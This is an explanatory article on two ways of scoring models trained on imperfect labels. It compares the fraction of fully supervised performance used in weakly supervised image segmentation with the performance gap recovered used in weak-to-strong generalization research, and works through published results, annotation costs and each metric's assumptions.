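# Fraction of fully supervised performance and performance gap recovered as measures of success

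## What do the two success metrics measure?

Most machine-learning models learn from labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled with the name of the object it shows, or an exam question with a proposed answer marked right or wrong. The labels that researchers treat as correct for a task are called its ground truth. Ground truth can be expensive to collect, and for some tasks people may be unable to supply it, so researchers also train models on labels that are cheaper, vaguer or partly wrong. To judge the result, they often train a second model on ground truth and compare the two.

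Researchers in weakly supervised computer vision divide the score of the model trained on weak labels by the score of the model trained on ground truth, which gives the fraction of fully supervised performance. Researchers in weak-to-strong generalization, a line of AI safety research, also account for the score of the weaker model that supplied the labels. They measure performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weaker model's score and the ground-truth model's score that the model trained on weak labels closes.

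### Boxes in place of pixel masks

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as cat, sofa or background, to every pixel of an image. The ground truth for each training image is a pixel mask that gives the correct class of every pixel, which annotators make by tracing each object. Khoreva, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Does It*, cite an estimate that this takes about fifteen times as long as drawing a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. *Hybrid supervised instance segmentation by learning label noise suppression* (2026) gives a somewhat smaller gap, estimating that boxes for all 2,975 training images of driving scenes cost 9.2% as much as masks.

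In vision, weak supervision means training on labels that are cheaper and less informative than the output the model has to produce. Bounding boxes are one kind. *Weakly Supervised Segmentation as Semantic-Based Regularization* (Colamonaco, Florea and Maene, 2026) also lists image-level tags, which only name the classes in the picture, and scribbles, which are strokes drawn across the objects. Scribbles can cover less than 3% of the pixels, according to *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* (2025). None of these labels specifies an object's exact outline. For example, a box around a cat marks the cat's outer limits but also contains pixels that belong to the sofa.

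The simplest way to train on boxes is to treat them as masks. Khoreva and colleagues fill each rectangle with the class of its object, put the smaller object in front where two rectangles overlap, and mark everything outside the rectangles as background. They then train an ordinary segmentation network on the result. Their better versions first estimate a rough outline inside each box. They train on 10,582 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a standard benchmark with 20 object classes. These photographs also have pixel masks, so Khoreva and colleagues could train the same network on those too. They changed only the labels and kept the network and the training and test procedure fixed. Without that control, we could learn little about the labels by comparing the two scores.

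### A weaker model's labels in place of correct ones

The second setting simulates a problem expected in the future. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a human reviewer may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run, and any labels the reviewer gives will contain mistakes. To study this problem before such models existed, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the superhuman one (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023).

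Their procedure needs three training runs. Suppose the task is to judge whether the proposed answer to each science question is correct. The researchers split the questions in half and fine-tune (further train) a small pretrained language model, one that has already learned from a large body of text, on the ground truth for the first half. This model, the weak supervisor, labels the second half, and some of its labels are wrong. The researchers then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune the larger pretrained model on ground truth instead.

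The student might learn to reproduce the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, because the training rewards matching them. But the student is a large model that may have learned a good deal of science in pretraining, in which case the flawed labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as eliciting what the student has already learned, not teaching it something new. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

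They call their problem a special type of weakly supervised learning, and at that level of generality the two fields do the same thing, but their labels differ in kind. A box is usually correct but doesn't fully answer the segmentation task, whereas the weak supervisor's label is a complete answer that may be wrong. Researchers can therefore score the weak supervisor directly on the same test as the student, but they can't score a set of boxes this way until somebody decides how to turn them into masks.

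### Accuracy and mean intersection over union

Both fields need a measure of how well a model does on test examples it did not see in training. For questions with one right answer, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's answer matches the ground truth. Segmentation can use accuracy too, by counting pixels instead of questions, but it works badly there because most images contain a lot of background.

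Suppose that an image has 100 pixels, of which 25 show a cat and 75 show background. A network that labels the whole image as background is right on 75 pixels, so its pixel accuracy is 75%, and it has not found the cat. Intersection over union (IoU) is harder to inflate in this way. For each class, it takes the pixels that the network labelled correctly and divides them by all the pixels that belong to the class, in the ground truth or in the prediction:

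IoU = correct / (true + predicted − correct)

Subtracting the correct pixels avoids counting them twice. Averaging the IoU over the classes gives the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The network that predicted only background has an IoU of 75 / (75 + 100 − 75), or 75%, for background and zero for cat, so its mIoU is 37.5%.

If another network marks 30 pixels as cat and gets 20 of them right, it has missed 5 cat pixels and mislabeled 10 background pixels as cat. Its pixel accuracy is 85%, only ten points higher than the useless network's. Its cat IoU is 20 / (25 + 30 − 20), about 57%, and its background IoU is 65 / (75 + 70 − 65), about 81%. Its mIoU is 69%, nearly double the useless network's.

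Real networks show a similar spread. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) gives the formulas for both measures and reports both for the same predictions. On photographs where about three quarters of the labels were background, its best network reached 90.3% pixel accuracy and 62.7% mIoU. *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) rates IoU as more informative than pixel accuracy because IoU accounts for pixels that a network wrongly assigns to a class. Long and colleagues already called mIoU the standard metric, and *DINOv3* (2025) still treats it as standard on three common segmentation benchmarks. Khoreva and colleagues average it over 21 classes, made up of 20 objects and the background. Papers often omit the percent sign and write "65 mIoU".

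### Why a raw score needs a reference point

Suppose that a network trained on boxes reaches 65 mIoU. Whether this is good depends on two things that the number does not contain.

A network's score depends partly on the difficulty of the dataset. Long and colleagues trained one of their network designs on full pixel labels for two datasets. It scored 59.4 on Pascal photographs with 21 classes and 29.2 on a set of Kinect images with 40 classes. A network trained on bounding boxes that scored 29 on the Kinect images would almost match the fully supervised result, while the same score on Pascal would be only about half of it.

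The fully supervised score also depends on the network. On the same Pascal validation set, the fully supervised model scored 39.8 mIoU when built on AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and 56.0 when built on the larger VGG16. A student with 40 mIoU would have matched full supervision on AlexNet but fallen 16 points short on VGG16. Accuracy has the same weakness. A student that answers 70% of science questions correctly may have reached its limit, or it might reach 95% with better labels.

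So computing the score requires a comparison model with the same architecture, trained on ground truth labels for the same task and tested on the same examples.

### The three scores and the two metrics

Three quantities are enough to define both metrics. All of them use the same measure, whether accuracy or mIoU, on the same test set.

- The student score, *s*, is the score of the model trained on weak labels.
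- The ceiling, *c*, is the score of the comparison model trained on ground truth. Vision papers often call it the fully supervised upper bound, and weak-to-strong papers call it the strong ceiling.
- The floor, *w*, is the score from which improvement counts. In PGR it is the weak supervisor's own score.

The fraction of full supervision, *R*, is the student score divided by the ceiling:

R = s / c

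Khoreva and colleagues report the fraction of fully supervised performance as "FS%" in their results. Its baseline is a score of zero.

PGR subtracts the floor from both terms before it divides:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered with a diagram and a description in words. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give a formula for it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, using three accuracies measured on the same target data. The denominator is the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, and the numerator is the part of that gap the student has closed.

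An invented case shows the arithmetic. Let the weak supervisor score 60, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80. Then

R = 70 / 80 = 87.5%

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 10 / 20 = 50%

Both figures correctly describe the same student on the same test. The student has seven eighths of the score that full supervision would have given it, and it has covered half of the 20 points between its supervisor's score and that one. The first percentage is out of 80 points and the second is out of 20, so it makes no sense to compare them as if the student had done better under *R*.

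The two metrics also reach zero at different points. Both are 100% when the student matches the ceiling model and above 100% when it does better. *R* is zero only if the student scores zero, while PGR is zero when the student matches its supervisor and negative when it does worse, which Jeon and colleagues observed when the supervisor had to label unfamiliar kinds of images.

### What each metric is for

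*R* measures how much quality remains when cheaper labels replace full ones, which is what someone with an annotation budget wants to know. If boxes cost about a tenth as much as masks and the invented student keeps 87.5% of the fully supervised score, masks would add ten points at about ten times the labelling cost, and the buyer can decide whether the points are worth it. The formula includes neither the labelling cost nor the quality of the weak labels. Leaving out label quality is reasonable from the buyer's side, because the buyer cares about the final network.

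PGR measures how far the student gets beyond its supervisor, towards what it could do. In weak-to-strong research, a high student score is not enough, because the student may only have copied its supervisor. If the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and the student learns to give the same answers, the student also scores 60% but does nothing that the supervisor could not do alone. Subtracting *w*, the supervisor's score, removes this copied part. This matters for the original worry about human supervision, because a model that only reproduced its reviewers' judgements, including their errors, would be of little help on tasks that the reviewers cannot judge.

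The ceiling, *c*, is calculated the same way for both metrics, but its meaning differs slightly. For someone buying labels, *c* is the score they would get by spending the full annotation budget. Burns and colleagues write that, intuitively, the ceiling should correspond to everything the strong model knows, fully applied to the task. A training run on ground truth can only estimate that ability.

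Both metrics require ground truth on the test set, to score every model in the comparison, and on training examples, to produce the ceiling model. This was easy in the box experiments because the Pascal masks already existed. Researchers therefore measure the savings from weak labels on datasets that already have full labels. A company that draws only boxes on its own new photographs can train the student but cannot compute *R* for it.

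The weak-to-strong experiments have the same dependence, and spending money is less likely to remove it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate. They use the correct labels for scientific and evaluation purposes, which they can do because the answers to their tasks are already available.

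## How does weakly supervised vision report results against full supervision?

Khoreva and colleagues summarise their experiments with a single percentage. A network trained on bounding boxes reaches about 95% of the quality of the same network trained on pixel masks. Other segmentation researchers have since reported their results in the same way.

### From boxes to approximate masks

Khoreva and colleagues first trained a network on filled rectangles. Its predictions fitted the objects better than the rectangles did, so they ran it over the training images, cleaned up its output and trained again on that. The clean-up included resetting any pixel outside the rectangles to background. Without such corrections, repeated training made the segmentation worse. After ten rounds, the network scored 61.2 mIoU on the 1,449 Pascal validation images.

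Khoreva and colleagues' best method needs only one round of training because it first improves the labels with two older techniques. GrabCut separates the object inside a box from its surroundings, and tends to place the boundary where neighbouring pixels differ in colour. Khoreva and colleagues replaced the colour differences with the output of a boundary-detection network and named this version GrabCut+. The other technique, MCG, generates many plausible object segments for each image. For each box, they kept the segment that overlapped it most.

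They then assigned the object's class to every pixel that both outlines included. They marked the other pixels in the box as "ignore", which means that the network's output there has no effect on training. If both outlines of a cat include its body but only one includes its tail, the network is trained on the body pixels and not on the tail pixels.

Keeping only the pixels where the MCG and GrabCut+ segments agree leaves fewer labelled pixels, but a larger share of the labels are right. An unmodified DeepLab segmentation network built on VGG16 scored 62.6 when trained on the MCG segments alone, 63.4 on GrabCut+ alone and 65.7 on the pixels where they agreed. Trained on the real masks, it scored 69.1.

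### The FS% column

The validation scores, 65.7 and 69.1, give a ratio of 95.1%. For the test set, Khoreva and colleagues report 95.7% in a column headed "FS%", based on scores of 67.5 for the box-trained network and 70.5 for the mask-trained one. The test figure is better evidence because they had used the validation images to choose between their methods. With a larger network, ResNet-101, the validation scores were 69.4 and 74.5, or 93.2%. The "95%" in the abstract is a fair rounding of these ratios, although the larger network lost somewhat more from training on boxes instead of masks.

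In *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation*, Li, Arnab and Torr (2018) use the same column heading. They built approximate masks from boxes by the same agreement rule and trained a more modern network. It scored 74.3 on the Pascal validation images, compared with 77.3 under full supervision, which gives an FS% of 96.1.

Li and colleagues also applied the measure to Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed from a car, where the result was lower. They used boxes to label countable objects such as cars and people ("things"), but only image tags for classes that boxes don't suit, such as road, sky and vegetation ("stuff"). The network reached 96.9% of the fully supervised score on things, 83.1% on stuff and 88.8% over all 19 classes. The same network produced all three figures, so the gap between things and stuff is most likely due to how much location information the labels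 contain.

### How close recent methods come

Image tags take the least effort to produce of any labels in common use, and on Pascal the best networks trained on them have passed 90% of fully supervised performance. Torabi, Gaihre and Majeed (2025), in *A Lightweight Transformer Framework for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, trained a version of SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network, on tags alone. They report results in a "Ratio (%)" column, with 92.4% for their network and 83.9% to 91.7% for ten earlier methods.

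The recent figures for box and point labels come from instance segmentation, in which the network draws a separate mask for each object. Researchers score it by average precision (AP), which counts a predicted object as correct only if the IoU between its mask and a true one exceeds a set threshold. *BEEP3D* (2025) uses box labels on three-dimensional scenes and reports about 98% of the fully supervised AP with each of two networks. *P2Object* (2025) uses a single point per object on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and reports the weakly and fully supervised scores but not their ratio.

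| Labels | Source | Task and network | Weak score | Full score | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tags | Torabi and colleagues | Pascal, SegFormer MiT-B5 | 78.2 mIoU | 84.6 mIoU | 92.4% |
| One point per object | *P2Object* | COCO, Mask R-CNN | 23.1 AP | 34.6 AP | 66.8% |
| One point per object | *P2Object* | COCO, Mask2Former | 28.3 AP | 46.1 AP | 61.4% |
| Boxes | *BEEP3D* | ScanNetV2, MAFT | ratio only | ratio only | 98.1% |

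*P2Object* describes its results as approaching fully supervised performance, which is generous for networks that keep about two thirds of that performance or less. The table also seems to rank tags above points, even though points also give an object's location. This is because the scores come from different tasks. Instance segmentation penalizes a network for merging two adjacent sheep into one region, while semantic segmentation does not. Percentages from different tasks therefore can't be compared.

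The order is as expected when the task stays the same. *MixSIS* (2026) generated approximate masks for the COCO training images from each kind of label and compared them with the original masks. Of the masks made from boxes, 95.7% matched an original mask, compared with 66.8% of those made from points and 48.5% of those made from tags. These figures show how often each kind of label lets a method produce a mask that fits a real object. They are not values of *R*, because they describe the training labels.

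Scribbles may come closest of all to full supervision. *Soft Self-labeling and Potts Relaxations for Weakly-Supervised Segmentation* reports that scribbles on about 3% of the pixels can outperform full masks with the same segmentation model, which would put *R* above 100%. The training method may partly explain this, since the scribble-trained model uses an extra loss that encourages neighbouring pixels to take the same class, while the comparison model trains on the standard loss alone.

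### What the labels cost

*R* helps a buyer of labels decide whether masks are worth the extra cost. Estimates of that cost vary. Song, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Box-driven Class-wise Region Masking and Filling Rate Guided Loss*, repeat the fifteen-to-one cost ratio of masks to boxes that Khoreva and colleagues cite, and add that a mask costs about sixty times as much as an image tag. *Hybrid supervised instance segmentation by learning label noise suppression* gives 79 seconds per object for a mask and 7 for a box, a factor of about eleven. For a whole Pascal image, it estimates 240 seconds for masks, 38 for boxes and 20 for tags, so masks take only about six times as long as boxes.

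The estimates differ more for Cityscapes. The same article estimates 23 minutes of mask drawing per image, while Li and colleagues cite the dataset creators' figure of more than an hour and a half. The lower estimate probably covers only the countable objects, while the higher one also includes road, buildings and everything else. Li and colleagues calculate that their boxes and tags take three minutes per image, about a thirtieth of the higher estimate. To interpret "89% of full supervision", a reader also needs to know the annotation times and which pixels they cover.

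### Score against budget

*R* compares two networks trained on the same number of images, but the money that pays for masks on 1,000 images would pay for boxes on perhaps 15,000. A fuller comparison plots the score against annotation time or money, with one curve for each kind of label, so that buyers can see which kind gives the higher score for their budget.

Khoreva and colleagues trained on enough combinations of labels to give a rough idea of such curves, though they don't draw them. They used 10,582 images from Pascal and 99,310 from COCO. The table below sets the effort of drawing boxes on the Pascal images at 1 and applies their fifteen-to-one ratio, assuming for simplicity that every image has the same number of objects.

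| Training labels | Relative cost | Validation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal boxes | 1 | 65.7 |
| Pascal boxes, with masks for 1,464 images | 2.9 | 65.8 |
| Pascal and COCO boxes | 10.4 | 68.9 |
| Pascal masks | 15 | 69.1 |
| Pascal masks and COCO boxes | 24.4 | 71.6 |
| Pascal and COCO masks | 156 | 72.3 |

If a score of 65.7 is enough, boxes take far less annotation effort than masks. But matching the 69.1 achieved with Pascal masks took boxes on more than ten times as many images, which required about two thirds as much effort as the masks. That reduction is much smaller than "95% of the quality for a fifteenth of the time" suggests, and it leaves out the work of finding 99,310 more photographs. Boxes look best again at the bottom of the table, where the Pascal images already have masks. There, adding boxes on COCO gains 2.5 points for about 9 units of effort, and replacing those boxes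 with masks gains another 0.7 points for 131 more units.

With their stronger network, Li and colleagues got 79.0 mIoU using masks for both Pascal and COCO, and 77.5 when they replaced the COCO masks with boxes. When the Pascal images had only boxes, the choice of labels for COCO made almost no difference (75.8 with masks, 75.7 with boxes). They suggest that the COCO masks are too roughly drawn to add much. If so, the curve depends on the quality of the masks as well as their number.

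A curve can also show how the score changes with the amount of labelling within each image. *Approximate Size Targets Are Sufficient for Accurate Semantic Segmentation* (2025) plots the score against scribble length and finds that shorter scribbles give steeply lower scores. If annotators also estimate the size of the objects, a single click per object gives nearly the same result as full-length scribbles. Reporting *R* only for full-length scribbles would not have shown that this option, which takes less annotation effort, works nearly as well.

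### What R assumes about zero and the ceiling

A ratio makes sense only if a useless model scores zero, which is nearly true on Pascal. If three quarters of the pixels are background, a network that predicts "background" everywhere gets an IoU of 75% on that class and zero on the other twenty, for an average of 3.6 mIoU. With a fully supervised score of 69.1, its *R* is about 5%.

A network that labels every pixel as background scores much higher when there are only two classes. *Region-Aware CAM* (2025) segments manufacturing defects, so every pixel is either defect or background, and the defects are tiny. On one dataset, its weakly supervised network reaches 68.93 mIoU against 77.80 for the best fully supervised network, so *R* is 88.6%. Both networks score almost exactly 100 IoU on background. A network that never found a defect would therefore score about 50 mIoU, giving an *R* of 64%.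 Most of the 88.6% comes from recognising background. PGR deals with this by measuring from a baseline other than zero.

Comparing methods by *R* is also fair only if the ceiling uses the same network as the student and is trained as well. Khoreva and colleagues divide every earlier method's score by that of their own fully supervised network, while Li and colleagues divide each method's score by the fully supervised result from that method's own paper. The choice makes a large difference for BoxSup, an earlier box-trained method that scored 62.0 on the validation images. The fully supervised network in the BoxSup paper reached only 63.8, so Li and colleagues list BoxSup at 97.2%, above the 96.1% for their own method, even though their method scored twelve points higher. With the 69.1 of Khoreva and colleagues as the ceiling, BoxSup's *R* would be 89.7%.

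Even within one column, a ratio may not match the ceiling for its listed network. Torabi and colleagues list PPL with 67.8 mIoU on ResNet-38 and a ratio of 87.3%. Their ceiling for ResNet-38 is 80.8, which would give 83.9%. The printed ratio matches the ceiling for ResNet-101, so either the network or the percentage in that row is probably wrong. Readers can catch this only because the table includes the scores. To check *BEEP3D*'s 98.1%, they have to look for the two AP values elsewhere in the paper.

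The numerator of *R* depends on the quality of the weak labels. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Scribble-Supervised Segmentation?*, trained a network on the usual Pascal scribbles and then on deliberately damaged versions. The mIoU fell from 70.08 to 63.24 with the shortest strokes they tested, and to 35.57 with the strokes moved furthest from their objects. The fully supervised score does not depend on the scribbles, so *R* would fall in the same proportion, by about a tenth in the first case and half in the second. Real annotators would seldom do so badly, but a published *R* applies to one set of annotations, and a company's own annotators may be more careless than the benchmark's.

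### Does losing 5% of the score cost 5% of the value?

Khoreva and colleagues write that their box-trained network reaches 95% of the "quality" of the mask-trained one. It is not necessarily 95% as useful, because the errors are not spread evenly over everything the user cares about.

Weak labels give the least information about exact outlines, so the missing 5% may come from errors at object boundaries. Li and colleagues report AP on Pascal at five thresholds for the same two networks. A predicted mask only has to match the object roughly at a threshold of 0.5, but it has to follow the outline closely at 0.9.

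| IoU needed to count as correct | Trained on boxes | Trained on masks | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.5 | 63.6 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 72% |

The predictions are the same in every row, and only the threshold for accepting them changes. Someone counting sheep from a drone would lose about a twentieth of the AP by training on boxes, while someone cutting objects out of photographs, which requires accurate edges, would lose more than a quarter. Khoreva and colleagues' instance segmentation results show the same decline, from 94% of fully supervised performance at 0.5 to 81% at 0.75, and their claim of about 95% for that task refers to the looser threshold.

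The loss can also be concentrated in particular classes. In Li and colleagues' Cityscapes experiment, where overall *R* is 88.8%, the IoU drops from 54.5 to 32.0 for poles and from 52.3 to 29.6 for fences. The network therefore keeps less than 60% of the fully supervised score on each of these classes, and 72% on traffic lights. It scores higher on buses and motorcycles with weak labels than with masks, and these gains partly hide the losses because mIoU weights every class equally. That weighting does not suit driver assistance, where outlining a bus more accurately would not make up for missing a pole.

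In the defect experiment, defects are the rarest class and the one that matters. Their IoU was 37.86 with weak supervision and 55.59 with full supervision, so weak supervision reached 68% of fully supervised performance, twenty percentage points below the ratio for mIoU. A factory that inspects parts for defects has no use for the background class, so it should use the 68% figure.

An average can also make weak supervision look worse than it is for a particular task. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a network on weak labels to segment two parts of the eye in medical scans, the optic disc and the smaller optic cup inside it. The network did worse than full supervision on the disc but matched or beat several fully supervised networks on the cup. Those networks had other architectures, so the comparison is less controlled than one against the same network trained with full supervision. Still,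 a clinic that needed only the cup might lose no performance by using the cheaper labels, while an average over both structures would have suggested a loss.

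## How does weak-to-strong research measure the gap recovered?

*R* is measured from zero, so a weak-to-strong student would get credit even for only matching its supervisor's score. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed measuring from the supervisor's score instead, and later papers have kept both their metric and their procedure.

### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues used a series of pretrained language models built like GPT-4. GPT-4 was the largest, and the smallest was pretrained with about one ten-millionth as much computing power. For each pair of a smaller and a larger model, they did the three training runs described earlier. They trained the supervisor and the ceiling model on ground truth, and the student on the supervisor's labels for new examples.

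The supervisor must label new examples because it has already seen the correct answers to its training examples and would probably make unusually few mistakes on them. Burns and colleagues also kept questions about the same passage in the same half of the data. On the language tasks, each label was a probability, such as a 70% chance that a proposed answer was correct, so the information given to the student included the supervisor's confidence.

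They ran the procedure on three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they turned 22 existing datasets into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing scores 50%. In the chess task, the model named the best next move in a puzzle. They trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles and the student on another 50,000, then tested on 5,000 more. The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use reward models to train chatbots such as ChatGPT, so this task is the closest of the three to the human supervision the experiment is meant to simulate.

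### Why the supervisor's score counts as zero

In theory, a student with unlimited data would fit its supervisor's labels perfectly, including the mistakes, so its PGR would be zero no matter how accurate the supervisor was.

Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, the rate at which the student and supervisor gave the same answer was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they can agree on a correct answer for at most 70%, so the student has repeated a mistake on at least 10%.

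Another experiment made it as easy as possible for the student to copy the supervisor's answer by writing that answer into each question. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%, although these students were still about as accurate as their supervisors.

### What the 2023 experiments found

On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across the datasets was about 25%. The paper's introduction reports that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained by a "GPT-2-level" model, so the 25% probably describes the most extreme pairing rather than the typical one.

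Burns and colleagues raised the median for that pairing to nearly 80% by adding a confidence loss to the training objective. This loss trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. The weight on the student's answer starts at zero and rises to 75% for the largest students, which reduces the penalty for confidently disagreeing with the supervisor. With this loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The loss slightly reduced the performance of smaller students, and on some datasets it had little effect or made results worse.

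PGR was lower on the other two tasks. On chess, it was above 40% for some pairings of similar size but close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student got larger. Training a chain of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before, improved the results when the gap between supervisor and student was large. On reward modelling, plain fine-tuning recovered roughly 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that current methods of training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

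The confidence loss has since produced more modest results with other models. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, an openly available language model, on three of the same datasets. They also tested their own method, which trains a classifier to estimate whether the large model can already answer a question correctly. If it probably can, they train it on its own answer instead of the supervisor's.

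| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy, *w* | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ceiling, *c* | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| PGR, plain fine-tuning | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| PGR, confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| PGR, selective method | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

The confidence loss recovered less than 80% of the gap on all three datasets, and on BoolQ it left the student worse than its supervisor. These results do not contradict the 2023 result, since Burns and colleagues saw the largest benefit when a very small model supervised GPT-4. But they suggest that "nearly 80%" should not be taken as the method's usual effect.

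### AlexNet as the supervisor on ImageNet

The language experiments have a weakness that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The larger models' pretraining data probably included many questions like those in the test, along with people's answers to them, which may have made the models' knowledge artificially easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in image classification to check whether the effect depended on this leakage.

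The task was to name the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The supervisor, the early image-recognition network AlexNet, classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were a ResNet-50 and a larger, more capable ViT-B/8. Both were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to label 40,000 photographs and kept another 10,000 for testing. They left the DINO networks unchanged and trained only a linear probe on top of each. The probe is a single layer that converts the network's description of an image (its features) into a class. The ceilings were the scores of probes trained on the correct labels.

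A linear probe does not alter the features, so AlexNet's labels could only help the probe connect existing features with class names. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the idea that a weak supervisor draws out information already in the student's features.

The table below gives the original results and those of a 2025 repeat by Jeon and colleagues. The PGR in the last row is calculated from their three accuracies.

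| Student | *w* | *s* | *c* | Gain, *s − w* | Gap, *c − w* | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 41.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/8, repeat | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 11.9 | 19.6 | 61% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require a model whose training data included the answers. The ViT-B/8 student was more accurate and gained nearly twice as many points over AlexNet as the other student, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was much further above AlexNet's accuracy.

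Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same supervisor and student designs and got a PGR about 19 points higher. Around 13 of those points come from the student's higher score and 5 from AlexNet's lower score. Jeon and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and length of training, while Burns and colleagues report a single learning rate, which may explain the student's higher score. PGR therefore depends on how the models are trained, and another team may get a quite different figure for the same pair.

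Jeon and colleagues also apply the metric to tasks without a single right answer. In one experiment, GPT-4o judged replies from a small language model, a larger student, and a larger model trained on the correct preferences. The three models won 59.8%, 61.4% and 67.0% of their comparisons, respectively, so the student recovered 22% of the gap. The formula works with any score, but here the result also depends on GPT-4o's judgement.

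### Earlier measures of the same kind in vision

Vision researchers were already using a formula of this form for a related problem, domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, a model trained on labelled images of one kind, the source domain, has to work on unlabelled images of another kind, the target domain.

An early example is digit recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained networks on the plain handwritten digits of the MNIST collection and tested them on the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits got 57.5% right, and one trained on labelled examples of the blended digits got 98.9%. Their method adds unlabelled blended digits to the training and encourages the network to use features that look the same in both domains. It reached 81.5%, and in brackets beside that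 score they print 57.9%, the share of the gap that it covered:

(81.5 − 57.5) / (98.9 − 57.5) = 24.0 / 41.4 = 57.9%

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, write the calculation as a formula and name it "closed gap". Their task is to find cars in three-dimensional laser scans of streets, and they score it by average precision:

closed gap = (AP of the method − AP of source only) / (AP of oracle − AP of source only) × 100%

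"Source only" is the detector before adaptation, and "oracle" is the same design trained on correct labels from the target domain. The closed gap has the same formula as PGR, with source only as *w* and oracle as *c*. In a transfer from American scans to European ones, the source-only detector scored 27.5, the adapted one 61.8 and the oracle 73.5, so the closed gap was 74.7%. *STAL3D* (2024) uses the same formula for the same kind of task.

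The floor in PGR is a less capable model that produced the student's labels. The digit experiments instead use a source-only model, which has the same design as the adapted model and learned from correct labels, but for the wrong kind of image. It doesn't label anything, so these experiments have no weak supervisor.

ST3D comes closer to weak-to-strong training, since a detector labels the target scans and then trains on its own labels. However, the first labels come from an improved version of the source-only detector, which Yang and colleagues train on source scans with randomly resized cars because American and European cars differ in size. This version already scores 54.7 on the European scans. If we use that score as the floor, as in PGR, the later training on its labels closes (61.8 − 54.7) / (73.5 − 54.7), or about 38% of the gap, instead of the published 75%. The published figure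 is higher because it also includes the gain from resizing.

When *w* is close to zero, the fraction of the gap closed, (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*), is approximately *s* / *c*, which is *R*. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Monocular 3D Object Detection via Self-Training* (2022) adapts detectors that work from a single camera image and score almost zero on the new images before adaptation. The reported 67% of the gap closed on one task is therefore also roughly the fraction of fully supervised performance.

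### What PGR assumes

PGR is informative only if the ceiling is clearly above the floor. Ganin and Lempitsky state a similar condition for their own measure. They call the network trained on target labels an upper bound, assuming that target data are abundant and the two domains differ considerably.

When *c − w* is small, small differences in score become large differences in PGR. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, the typical error from the choice of questions. An error of that size in *s* moves PGR by 7 points if *c − w* is 20 points, and by 70 points if *c − w* is 2. The true uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller, since all three models take the same test and may get the same questions wrong.

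On medical exam questions, Jeon and colleagues report a score of 25.7% for the supervisor and 27.6% for the ceiling model, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning brought the student to 26.0%, a PGR of 17.9%, and the confidence loss brought it to 26.3%, a PGR of 30.5%. The large difference in PGR amounts to three more right answers per thousand questions.

PGR no longer makes sense if the ceiling falls below the floor. Suppose the supervisor scores 80, the ceiling model 78 and the student 76. The numerator is −4 and the denominator is −2, so the student's PGR is 200% even though it scored the worst of the three. This can happen in practice, since Burns and colleagues mention datasets on which larger models do worse even when trained on ground truth. They take the median over 22 datasets, which keeps one such result from dominating the summary.

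The supervisor's score must also be the right zero point for measuring the student's progress. This is reasonable if the alternative to training the student is to use the supervisor. But the student can often do the task to some extent before fine-tuning. On chess, where the models had seen many games in pretraining, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR cannot show this decline because its formula does not include the score before fine-tuning.

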